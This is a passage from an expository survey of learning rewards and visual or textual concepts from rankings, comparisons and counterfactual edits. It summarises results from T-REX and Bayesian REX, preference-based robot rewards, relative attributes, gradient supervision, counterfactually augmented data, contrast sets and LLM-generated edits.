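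The Atari experiments had this problem because better players survive longer, so game length rises with the ranking. Using clips of equal length, as T-REX does, removes length from the comparison but can't determine whether a constant has been added to every state's reward. A positive constant rewards every extra moment of play. Brown and colleagues therefore compared D-REX with a reward of 1 for each moment survived. D-REX scored higher in six of seven games, so it had learned more than how to stay alive. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, the survival reward alone beat the best demonstration.

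Brown and colleagues then evaluated a Beam Rider policy that does nothing until the game times out after almost 100,000 steps. Its true score was zero, but Bayesian REX predicted an average reward of 102.5 for it, against 57.6 for the best of four policies that played the game. The spread of candidate rewards indicated a problem, because the idle policy earned −1,557 or less in the worst 5 per cent of them. In Seaquest, the idle policy looked good even by this worst-case measure. Adding one recording of idle play to the ranking as a bad example corrected the error.

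### Accurate on the test, wrong in use

A learner suffers from causal confusion when it relies on something that merely accompanies the outcome that matters. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this systematically in simulated robot tasks. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to expert behaviour, labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts using the true reward, and learned a new reward from the labels.

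| Task | Test pairs in correct order | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning let the arm move at speeds far outside the range in that data. The learned reward gave 45.0 points to the spinning policy and 3.4 to a policy that reached the target.

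Almost all the feeding robot's training attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward movement in one direction instead of closeness to the mouth. As a result, the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Test accuracy was high in both tasks despite these failures, because the test pairs came from the same kinds of attempts as the training pairs.

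Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, because the robot needs the input that misled it there, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Penalising behaviour that strayed from the training data made performance worse. For scratching, a ready-made input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch helped a great deal, while more data and larger networks did not. This last result supports teaching a difficult feature separately, as with feature traces, before learning a reward from whole attempts.

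Wrong labels were also a problem. In one test, a simulated teacher mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the pairs, and collecting more pairs at that error rate appeared to make the behaviour worse. T-REX's tolerance of 15 per cent wrong labels on a hopping task may therefore not carry over to other tasks. Running was an exception to the general pattern, since the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one given enough pairs. The true reward for running depends almost entirely on forward speed, which leaves less room for confusion.

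### Learning from failures as well as progress

Later work often uses rankings in settings that limit these errors. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), from the game company Electronic Arts, used T-REX to add rewards to stored recordings, then trained a policy on those recordings alone. The training method keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, which should give it fewer chances to exploit mistakes in the learned reward in unfamiliar states.

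On 12 sets of simulated robot data, TROFI's scores added up to 1,017, compared with 992 for training on the true reward. TROFI's total uses whichever share of ranked recordings (5, 10, 50 or 100 per cent) worked best for each dataset. With the same share throughout, its totals lie between 960 and 987, close to but below the total for the true reward. Ranking 5 per cent of the recordings worked about as well as ranking all of them. The rankings again came from true scores, not from people.

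*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with progress labels to train a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For a successful attempt, the progress label is the share of the video that has passed. A failed attempt has no such label, since a robot may almost finish and then drop the object, but the model can learn to rank it below a success at the same task. The researchers also ranked videos of the requested task above videos of other tasks, and normal videos above partly reversed ones. They cut every video to eight frames so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality.

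They then tested whether models could rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes absent from training. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, a model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. All three models tracked progress within successful videos almost equally well, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.95. A model can therefore track progress closely in a successful attempt and still be poor at recognising failure. This is a weakness of rewards that rely only on the order of frames in expert videos. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) adds more detail about failures by training its model to predict the type of failure and the state of any recovery.

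On a real robot arm, reinforcement learning with Robometer's reward raised success on one task from 20 to 85 per cent in at most 45 minutes. With a rival reward model, success reached only 55 per cent, partly because that model often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. The robot improved on its starting policy, but Robometer's training data included many expert demonstrations, so the result isn't evidence that the robot can outperform the best of them.

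## How are visual concepts taught by comparing images?

Ranking whole attempts from worst to best mixes together every property that improves. Computer-vision researchers have mostly asked people to compare images by one named property at a time. They turned to comparisons because many visual properties have no sharp boundary. *Testing using Privileged Information by Adapting Features with Statistical Dependence* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who cannot say where sporty shoes end and non-sporty ones begin, but can easily say which of two shoes is sportier.

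### Relative attributes

In computer vision, an attribute is a visible property that people have a word for, such as "furry" or "smiling". Researchers used to teach attributes with yes-or-no labels. In *Relative Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) objected to these labels, using as an example a photograph of the actor Hugh Laurie with an expression between a smile and a straight face. People may disagree about whether he is smiling, but they can still agree that he is smiling less than Scarlett Johansson in a second photograph and more than Jared Leto in a third.

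Parikh and Grauman therefore trained a separate score for each attribute on two kinds of pairs. In an ordered pair, one image has more of the attribute, and in a similar pair both have about the same amount. The score is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is a list of numbers that summarises the image's texture and, for faces, its colours. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\Big(\sum_{\text{ordered}} \xi_{ij}^2 + \sum_{\text{similar}} \gamma_{ij}^2\Big)$$

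subject to

$$w\cdot(x_i - x_j) \ge 1 - \xi_{ij} \;\text{ (ordered)}, \qquad |w\cdot(x_i - x_j)| \le \gamma_{ij} \;\text{ (similar)}$$

In an ordered pair, the image with more of the attribute should score at least 1 higher, and $\xi$ is the shortfall when it doesn't. For a similar pair, $\gamma$ is the gap between two scores that should be equal. If the scores in an ordered pair are only 0.4 apart, the shortfall is 0.6 and the penalty is $0.36C$, while a similar pair with the same gap has a penalty of $0.16C$. An ordered pair with a gap of 1 or more has no penalty, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing the two scores apart even then. The first term keeps the weights small, so the learner can't widen every gap just by scaling up the weights. It has to find a direction in which even the closest ordered pairs lie well apart.

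Training a yes-or-no classifier and treating its confidence as the strength of the attribute is simpler than training a ranker, but less accurate. A classifier only has to put each image on the correct side of a boundary, so the order of the images beyond that boundary is arbitrary. Parikh and Grauman compared the two methods on 2,688 outdoor scenes from eight categories and about 800 photographs of eight public figures. The ranker put 89 per cent of test pairs of scenes and 82 per cent of pairs of faces in the correct order, compared with 80 and 67 per cent for the classifier.

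The ranker had more information than the classifier because it learned from an order of the eight categories, while the classifier learned only which categories had the attribute. The attributes were judged for whole categories rather than for each photograph. For instance, a colleague ordered the eight people from least to most smiling, and every photograph was given its person's place in that order, in both training and testing. A ranker could therefore do well partly by recognising who was in the picture.

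Relative attributes also let a person describe a category without supplying any pictures of it, for example by saying that bears are furrier than giraffes but less furry than rabbits. The program sets a bear's expected furriness halfway between the averages for the other two animals. It estimates the other attributes the same way, then assigns a new image to the category whose expected scores fit best. With pictures of six categories and descriptions of two, this method was more accurate than methods based on yes-or-no attributes. With pictures of only three categories, it was no longer more accurate than a version that used the classifier's scores.

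In a further test, 18 people read a computer-generated description based on three attributes and guessed which of three images it described. Their first guess was right 48 per cent of the time with relative descriptions and 34 per cent with yes-or-no descriptions. Blind guessing would be right a third of the time, so the yes-or-no descriptions barely helped.

### "Like this, but more formal"

*WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2015) used these scores for image search. A shopper picks a shoe from a page of results and asks for something similar but more formal. The simplest version of the program counts how many of the shopper's requests each image satisfies and shows the images with the highest counts first.

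Kovashka and colleagues trained their system on comparisons of individual images instead of orderings of whole categories. Up to five crowd workers said which image in a pair had more of an attribute, or that both had the same amount, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which most workers agreed. The category orderings had contradicted 23 per cent of people's judgements about smiling. Training on individual images reduced the share of wrongly ordered test pairs from 26.1 to 22.9 per cent for shoes and from 38.9 to 33.4 per cent for scenes, but raised it slightly for faces, from 28.4 to 30.2 per cent. Dropping disputed pairs makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases that would show where people understand a word differently. The search assumes that all users perceive an attribute in the same way, so a shopper with an unusual idea of "formal" gets results based on the majority's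 idea.

The researchers compared attribute feedback with marking images as similar or dissimilar to the target. When the shopper could comment on shoes that already resembled the target, attribute feedback scored 0.39 and marking scored 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the results. On faces, marking scored higher, 0.64 to 0.58, when some of the images were close to the target and others were far from it. That collection contained only eight people, so marking one picture of the right person helped find other pictures of that person. In these tests, a program simulated the user's answers from its own attribute scores. When people gave the answers, in 16 searches per collection, attribute feedback kept most of its advantage, although the two methods did about equally well on scenes.

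A second version of the system chooses the questions itself. It picks the image in the middle of the range for one attribute, asks whether the target has more or less of that attribute, and moves to the middle of the remaining half. In simulated searches, it took an average of 12 rounds to bring the target into the top 40 results for shoes, 10 for scenes and 4 for faces. Asking about the current best guess instead took 21, 21 and 9 rounds.

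When an answer seems to rule out half of the images, the program lowers their probability but keeps them, so later answers can bring them back. Discarding half of an ordered set at each step is an efficient way to find a boundary, but only if every answer is right. When Kovashka and colleagues tried discarding images this way, they lost the true target in about 93 per cent of searches, because the program's scores don't match what people see closely enough.

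### Neural rankers

The early rankers depended on image summaries that researchers had designed by hand. In *Deep Relative Attributes*, Souri, Noury and Adeli (2015) trained a neural network to learn the summary and the score together, using the Bradley–Terry loss with a target of 0.5 for similar pairs. To see where any gain came from, they also ran the 2011 ranking method on image summaries from an existing network trained to recognise objects. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in the correct order.

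| Images | 2011 method | 2011 method with ready-made network features | Souri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scenes | 88.8 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| Eight public figures | 80.6 | 84.3 | 94.5 |
| Shoes, clear differences | 89.6 | 90.8 | 95.7 |
| Shoes, subtle differences | 61.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |

Most of the improvement came from better features for scenes and from training the features on the comparisons for the public figures, although a network that learns to recognise eight faces can also learn each person's place in the order. On another collection of faces, where people had compared individual photographs, the network reached 82.2 per cent, while a method that looked for the relevant part of the face reached 84.7. The network in *End-to-End Localization and Ranking for Relative Attributes* (2016) learns where to look, such as at the mouth for "smiling", from the comparisons alone.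 *Relative Attribute Classification with Deep Rank SVM* (Ahmed and Yanikoglu, 2020) combined a neural network with a margin-based ranking loss and beat the best earlier average accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

### Differences people don't see or don't mention

A ranker gives almost any two images different scores, but people often see no difference. *Just Noticeable Differences in Visual Attributes* (Yu and Grauman, 2015) cites earlier work in which judges comparing shoes saw no difference 40 per cent of the time. The score gap that people notice varies from one kind of image to another, so Yu and Grauman's program also checks whether people saw a difference in similar pairs from the training data. They tested how well it decided whether a difference was noticeable, using F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 100. On faces the program scored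 74.0, compared with 63.5 for a method that treats any gap below a fixed size as a tie. On shoes the lead was smaller, 63.8 to 60.1.

Adding similar pairs to the ranker's training barely changed its predictions. This fits what Burges and colleagues found with ties in their artificial ranking task. Ties may still be useful as answers, since simulated shoppers found their target in fewer rounds when they could ask for something "equally sporty".

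Even when people see a difference, they may not mention it. Chen and Grauman (2018), in *Compare and Contrast*, showed seven people each pair of images and asked which of ten attributes differed most noticeably. At least three of the seven picked the same attribute for 77 per cent of the shoe pairs and 87 per cent of the face pairs, which is well above chance, though three out of seven is still a minority. People often did not pick the attribute with the widest gap in scores. A model trained on their answers, using both images' scores on all ten attributes, was 20 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative on shoes and 6 to 15 points more accurate on faces.

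These results matter for methods that treat any feature a person leaves out as irrelevant, as Peng and colleagues' method does with the forager's mushrooms. The forager may have left out a relevant feature because they noticed another one first. A learner can still get information from the omission if it has a model of what people tend to mention. When Chen and Grauman added such a model to WhittleSearch, the target ranked higher in the first few rounds of simulated searches, with no extra questions for the user.

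### Generating the missing comparisons

Photographs from the web may not include the subtle differences that a ranker most needs to learn. In *Thinking Outside the Pool* (Yu and Grauman, 2019), one network therefore chooses settings for an image generator to produce pairs that are difficult for the current ranker. Crowd workers label the pairs, though they rejected 17 per cent because they couldn't make them out. The ranker then trains on the labelled pairs along with pairs of real photographs.

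To test this, Yu and Grauman kept the number of human labels the same and replaced half of the real pairs with generated ones. Compared with training on real pairs alone, accuracy rose for seven of eight face attributes. The exception was "mouth open", which fell from 87.5 to 79.2 per cent, a drop the researchers attribute to the image generator. For shoes, accuracy rose for five of ten attributes, stayed the same for two and fell for three, so their claim that the method "nearly always outperforms" training on real pairs alone holds for faces but not for shoes. Generated pairs may help most where real ones are scarce, since the face collection had only about 500 labelled pairs per attribute, compared with about 4,000 for shoes.

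They also tried keeping all the real pairs and adding generated ones that nobody had labeled. The program can order the images in each generated pair by the generator's settings, which specify how sporty each shoe should be. Accuracy rose for all ten shoe attributes and six of the eight face attributes.

### Turning a pair into a direction

The images in these comparisons can differ in many ways, so people need the attribute's name to know which difference to judge. The images in a minimal pair differ only in the feature that matters, so the difference itself identifies that feature. Ordinary training uses little of this information because it shuffles the examples and doesn't indicate which labelled images belong together.

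Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, keep the pairs together and add a second loss. It uses the network's gradient $g$, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. For a pair $x_i$ and $x_j$, the loss compares this direction with the difference between the two images:

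$$L_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot \hat g}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert \hat g\rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_x f(x_i), \quad \hat g = x_j - x_i$$

The loss is 0 when the two directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles. Training adds it, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the ordinary loss for wrong labels.

Suppose a network has to detect people, and most surfboards in its training photographs have a person on them. To simplify, let the input be two numbers, one for evidence of a person and one for evidence of a surfboard. A pair of images shows a surfboard alone and the same surfboard with a rider, so their inputs differ by (1, 0). If the gradient of the network's "person" score, the direction in which the score rises fastest, is along (0.6, 0.8), the network relies more on the board than on the person, and the loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Training turns the gradient towards (1, 0), where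 the board no longer affects the score. In the experiments, the input was a list of 2,048 numbers that another network had extracted from the photograph.

The loss also discourages the network from using anything else that the two images share. This suits the surfboard example, but some concepts depend on several features. For example, a score might be a weighted sum of two relevant features. If nine in ten pairs change only the first feature and the rest change only the second, by the same amount, this loss is lowest when the weights are in the ratio 9 to 1, regardless of how important each feature really is. The ordinary loss counteracts this, but the teacher's choice of pairs can still distort the weights.

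Teney and colleagues tested the method on detecting 80 kinds of object in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Other researchers had already used a program to paint selected objects out of the photographs. The table gives the mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy on which 100 is perfect.

| Training | Original images | Edited images | Edited images with object combinations absent from training |
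|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Original and edited images | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| The same, with the gradient loss | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| The same, with the gradient loss on random pairs | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

Adding edited images to the training data raised the score on edited images by 5.9 points, and the gradient loss added another 1.2. The gain on unfamiliar combinations was smaller, but more than half of it came from the gradient loss. The gain disappeared with random pairs, so the network benefited from knowing which images belonged together.

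The evidence is weaker for answering questions about images. Teney and colleagues made pairs by hiding the parts of an image that people had looked at when they answered. They tested on questions whose opening words no longer hinted at the same answers as in training. With the stronger of two starting models, the gradient loss raised accuracy from 46.0 to 46.8 per cent, but the whole gain came from yes-or-no questions. They warn that scores on these questions vary a lot, and that a model giving the same answer every time can exceed 62 per cent on them. They trained and tested the weaker model only on questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no. The loss lowered its accuracy from 45.0 to 44.7 per cent, and from 40.6 to 38.3 per cent on a version of the test that showed only the relevant parts of each image. They nevertheless describe improvements over both models.

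### Editing pictures and captions together

Painting out an object can only produce pairs in which something is missing. Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, automatically generated pairs in which one thing replaces another:

1. A language model replaces one noun in a COCO caption, turning "a small child lounges with a remote in his hand" into the same sentence with "toy".
2. An image generator draws both captions. It reuses part of its internal processing from the first image for the second, so that the child, the pose and the background stay much the same.
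3. The generator makes 100 such pairs of images for each pair of captions. Another model, CLIP, turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, and the program keeps the pair whose change in images best matches the change in captions.

The third step compares the directions of two differences, much as the gradient loss does. The process produced 34,820 images with captions. When annotators matched each image to one of the two captions, they chose the intended one for 79 per cent of the images generated from original captions and 67 per cent of those generated from edited captions. Some edits are probably incomplete because the second image shares so much with the first.

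Le and colleagues then had existing models search the collection for the caption that belonged to each image. BridgeTower, a model from 2022, ranked the right caption first for 21.7 per cent of the images, 51 per cent lower than its result on the ordinary photographs and captions. On the images that annotators had matched correctly it reached 26.4 per cent, a fall of 41 per cent, so faulty images explain only part of the difficulty. The results for FLAVA, also from 2022, fell by 57 per cent when it searched for captions but by only 16 per cent when it searched for images. The new collection has twice as many captions as the original set, which may have made the search harder. Having a model choose between the two captions in a pair would test more directly whether it can detect the edit. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do much better.

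Training CLIP on the generated pairs improved its results on several image collections from other sources. Including the images that annotators had mismatched did not worsen the results, so the human check may be unnecessary. This also suggests that some of the benefit may come from more varied images, whether or not each pair shows the intended contrast.

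## What do text classifiers learn from counterfactual edits?

Most people can turn an unfavourable film review into a favourable one by changing a few words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to make such edits and trained text classifiers on the original and edited texts together, which they called counterfactually augmented data. They wanted the classifiers to rely less on spurious features, which are correlated with a label in the training data but not in general.

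### Editing reviews and sentences

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw a review from the film site IMDb and a new label. They had to make the new label accurate with only the few changes needed, while keeping the text coherent. One worker replaced "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" with "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8 out of 10. Others added sarcasm or swapped adjectives. Workers earned $0.65 per edit, which took about five minutes. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2 per cent, leaving 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

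Two workers edited each review, and they often changed different words. On average, both workers changed only 25.5 per cent of the places that either one changed, and about 16 per cent in the longest reviews. The researchers kept one of the two versions at random, so each pair shows one of several ways to reverse the opinion.

The second task was natural language inference, in which a classifier labels a pair of sentences by whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. For example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" makes "Students are indoors" true. A worker changed the second sentence to "Students are on the soccer field", which the first sentence makes false. Other workers edited only the first sentence.

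### Training on one version, testing on the other

The table shows the percentage of reviews that two classifiers labelled correctly. The support vector machine gives each word a weight and ignores word order. BERT is a neural network that had already learned from a large body of general text.

| Training reviews | SVM on originals | SVM on edits | BERT on originals | BERT on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
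| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The support vector machine trained only on original reviews did no better than chance on edited ones. Training it on eleven times as many originals raised its score on edited reviews by 10 points, and adding the 1,700 edited reviews to that larger set raised it by another 15. BERT was much less easily misled by spurious patterns, perhaps because they did not hold in the general text it was pretrained on. Replacing half of the training data with edited reviews made both classifiers slightly worse on original reviews.

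BERT had more trouble with the inference task. After training on about 1,700 original pairs, it labelled 72.2 per cent of original test pairs correctly but only 39.7 per cent of pairs with an edited first sentence, where always giving the most common answer would score 34.6 per cent. Training on 8,300 pairs that included edits raised its accuracy to 64.6 per cent on the edited pairs and 73.5 per cent on the originals. When all 8,300 training pairs were originals, it scored 44.6 per cent on the edited pairs and 77.8 per cent on the originals.

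These edits also weakened a known shortcut. A classifier can often predict the label from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the original data tended to use certain words for certain labels. A small network given only that sentence reached 60.2 per cent accuracy after training on 8,300 original pairs, and 44.0 per cent when the training data included edits. Editing the first sentence pairs the same second sentence with several labels, so the second sentence no longer reveals the label by itself.

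Classifiers trained on edits score well on test edits partly because the same workers wrote both sets, following the same instructions. Text from other sources is a better test. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and compared training on a mix of originals and edits with training on the same number of texts, all originals. The edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons and raised BERT's accuracy by 3.6 to 5.1 points. Later studies have not always found such gains.

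### What happens to the word "horror"

Suppose 100 of the original reviews contain the word "horror", 70 of them unfavourable and 30 favourable. A classifier that weighs words will learn to count "horror" against a film. Workers editing the reviews to reverse their sentiment have no reason to change the word, since it names a genre and expresses no opinion, so the edited versions contain it in 70 favourable and 30 unfavourable reviews. A classifier trained only on the edits will count it in a film's favour. The two sets combined contain the word in 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews, so the word alone doesn't predict whether a review is favourable.

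When the support vector machine was trained on one set alone, it gave high weights to "romantic", "works" and "my" as well as to "horror", "script" and "minutes". When it was trained on both sets, these words no longer predicted the label. The reversal in the edited reviews also helps explain the poor scores in the cross-tests, where the same words appear with the opposite labels.

Classifiers trained on counterfactual edits learn to ignore every word that the editor leaves in place, whether or not it matters. If a reviewer calls a film "dull and slow" and the editor changes only "dull", the classifier also learns to ignore "slow".

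### A causal explanation

The researchers' first paper drew only loosely on ideas about causation. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2021) develops them in a simple model. Let $x_1$ be the amount of praise in a review and $x_2$ the amount of discussion of horror. Only praise determines the label $y$, but a hidden factor, such as a link between genre and production quality, affects both. With perfect measurements of praise, a linear regression gives horror a weight of zero.

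The trouble starts when the learner measures praise with some error. If every effect and every variance in the model is 1, and the error in measuring praise has variance $v$, the weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2v}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{v}{3 + 2v}$$

Without error, the weights on praise and horror are 1 and 0. At $v = 1$ they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at $v = 3$ they are equal. Horror helps the learner because it contains some of the information about praise that was lost to measurement error. The researchers argue that a network trained on a limited number of reviews represents the meaning of their words imperfectly, which has much the same effect as measurement error even though the words themselves are recorded exactly.

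An edit changes the praise in a review but not the horror. Once every level of $x_2$ occurs equally often with high and low praise, $x_2$ is uncorrelated with both praise and label, so its weight is zero regardless of the size of the error. In a second version of the model, the direction of cause is reversed, and the reviewer's opinion produces the words. The editor then writes the review that the reviewer would have written if they had held the opposite opinion.

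According to the model, random noise in the passages people edited should also push a classifier towards spurious features and lower accuracy most on data from other sources. Noise in the remaining passages should lower accuracy on reviews from the same source as the training data but do less harm elsewhere, or even help. To test this, the researchers replaced words in the training reviews with random ones and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

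| Classifier | Words replaced | IMDb reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | All edited words | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | All other words | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | All edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All other words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The strong form of the prediction held for the support vector machine, whose accuracy on Yelp rose slightly after random words replaced most of each review. BERT lost 13.6 points, so only the weaker form held for it. BERT processes words in context, which may be why it lost accuracy when most of the text was nonsense. In the inference task, noise in the words that people had marked as relevant also reduced accuracy far more than noise elsewhere. But the researchers had selected sentence pairs with at least ten marked words, so noise in the marked words often replaced more of the text.

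When a program chose the "important" words, using either a network's attention or the slope of its output, the results did not follow the predicted pattern. The people who edited the reviews had therefore contributed something that these methods missed. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and note that a spurious feature may carry over to some new data. For example, a link between genre and opinion learned from book reviews will be useless for kitchen appliances but may work well for audiobooks.

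### Contrast sets

Small edits can also show what a classifier has failed to learn. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well, often its creators, to edit some of its test examples in ways that usually changed the right answer. One example pairs two photographs with a sentence about two similarly coloured chow dogs face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false. The original and its edits form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set only if it answers every example correctly.

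The team did this for ten datasets and tested each with a model that was at or near the best of its time. The scores below use each dataset's usual measure and are out of 100.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Checking a sentence against two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Judging film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Putting events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
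| UD English | Parsing grammar | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Deciding whether a view supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Answering questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Working out who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a described effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answering yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
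| MC-TACO | Judging how often or how long things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Consistency is bound to be lower than accuracy, because one mistake makes a whole set count as wrong, but the grammar result is still striking. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" modifies "talks", whereas in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser had scored above 95 per cent on a standard test, but it hardly ever changed its answer when that phrase changed.

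The edited examples might have been harder than the originals. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits answered the original and edited versions, and they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited ones. Their largest drop was on Quoref, where the model lost 15.1 points, so harder questions may account for a good part of the model's drop. On film reviews, the model lost 9.6 points, though people lost almost nothing. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better.

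Most edits took one to three minutes each, so 1,000 examples needed about 17 to 50 hours of expert work. Grammar was the exception, at 15 minutes per sentence. A test set can be fairly small, which limits the total work, but training usually needs more examples.

Gardner and colleagues deliberately kept contrast sets out of the training data. Editors have habits, and a model trained on their edits can learn those habits. For example, if most edits to sentences about dogs change the number, a model can do well on similar test edits by attending mostly to numbers. Even without this problem, a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can't prove that it is right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

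### Edits written by language models

Automatic editing was still poor in 2021. The causal study also tried four programs that reverse the sentiment of a text, and on Amazon reviews, no program's edits worked better as training data than an equal number of originals. Language models have since made fluent edits easy to produce, and researchers now generate thousands of them.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) uses such edits for both training and testing. The program first looks for word pairs that go with one label. For instance, "Nobody is" appeared 1,784 times in the second sentences of an inference dataset, always with the label "contradiction". A language model then rewrites the first sentence to change the label, and the program keeps the result only if every judge model accepts it. Training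 on these pairs, mixed with fresh samples of the original data, raised consistency from 63.5 to 81.0 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary examples was 88.4 per cent, a point below the standard classifier's. Because the same process produced the training and test pairs, some of the gain may come from learning how that language model edits.

Other systems use a classifier to check whether an edit has worked. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, in which a language model edits a text and a classifier labels the result. If the label is not the intended one, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. An edit counts as valid when the classifier's label changes, even if the correct label does not. In one case the system had to make the sentence "The girl is outside" false. Its first attempt correctly put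 the girl inside with her scooter, but the classifier labeled the relation neutral, so the system rejected the edit.

For film reviews, iFlip's edits seem to work about as well as human ones. A classifier trained only on the original reviews was 75.0 per cent accurate on Amazon reviews. Adding iFlip's edits raised accuracy to between 88.0 and 89.3 per cent, depending on the type of feedback, and adding human edits raised it to 89.5. The training sets with edits were also larger, which may explain part of the improvement. In the inference task, accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 40.9 per cent without edits, between 37.5 and 44.1 with iFlip's edits to the second sentence, and 58.4 with human edits. Edits to news articles improved accuracy on the original news collection, but with the smallest of the three language models they lowered accuracy on BBC articles from 62.8 to below 49 per cent.

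*Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also uses the classifier being improved. The classifier's attention selects three phrases in the first sentence, and a language model proposes replacements for each. The classifier then scores each proposal by how far it shifts the classifier's answer towards the new label. High-scoring and low-scoring proposals form preference pairs, which train the language model to write more edits like the high-scoring ones.

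On a subset of ambiguous inference examples, adding the language model's edits to the training data raised the classifier's F1 score from 58.3 to 64.9, while human edits raised it to 61.3. The model's edits also improved scores on three other test sets by 2 to 3 points. There were probably far fewer human edits, since the published training set contains 6,664 and the language model produced 16,403. The generated edits worked best when each counted for about half as much as an original example. At equal weight, the score on the ambiguous examples fell to 60.9.

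### Seven hundred pairs of arguments

A classifier trained to detect fallacies may learn to treat words such as "therefore" as signs of a fallacy and flag sound arguments that contain them. Singh (2026) had GPT-4 write 703 pairs, each with a valid argument and a fallacious one, in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one pair, a man has not eaten for 12 hours, and the valid argument concludes that he is probably hungry, while the fallacious one concludes that he must be a terrible guitar player.

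Singh added the pairs to a training set of news comments and tested the classifier on 300 arguments, most of them from Reddit. The false-positive rate, the share of valid arguments that the classifier called fallacious, fell from 64 per cent (96 of 150) to 26.7 per cent (40 of 150). The classifier also caught 95.3 per cent of the real fallacies, up from 84.0. A standard test on news comments like those in the training set would have shown almost none of this improvement, because the F1 score there rose only from 86.2 to 86.6.

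The result is promising, but it rests on one training run per version and a test set of only 300 arguments, in which about 60 per cent of the valid arguments contained misleading cues such as "experts say". Singh also used results on those 300 arguments to choose how often to repeat the pairs in training. He didn't train a version on an equal number of extra unpaired arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of contrast from that of more varied data. Some pairs are also far from minimal. In the sample pair given to GPT-4 to imitate, a plant dies from lack of sunlight in one argument and after a rock song in the other, and most of the wording differs.

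General language models can do this task without special training, though their results depend on how the prompt is worded. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, wrongly flagged 9.3 per cent of the valid arguments when the prompt explained the two labels, and 54 per cent when the prompt only asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy.

### Organising the examples

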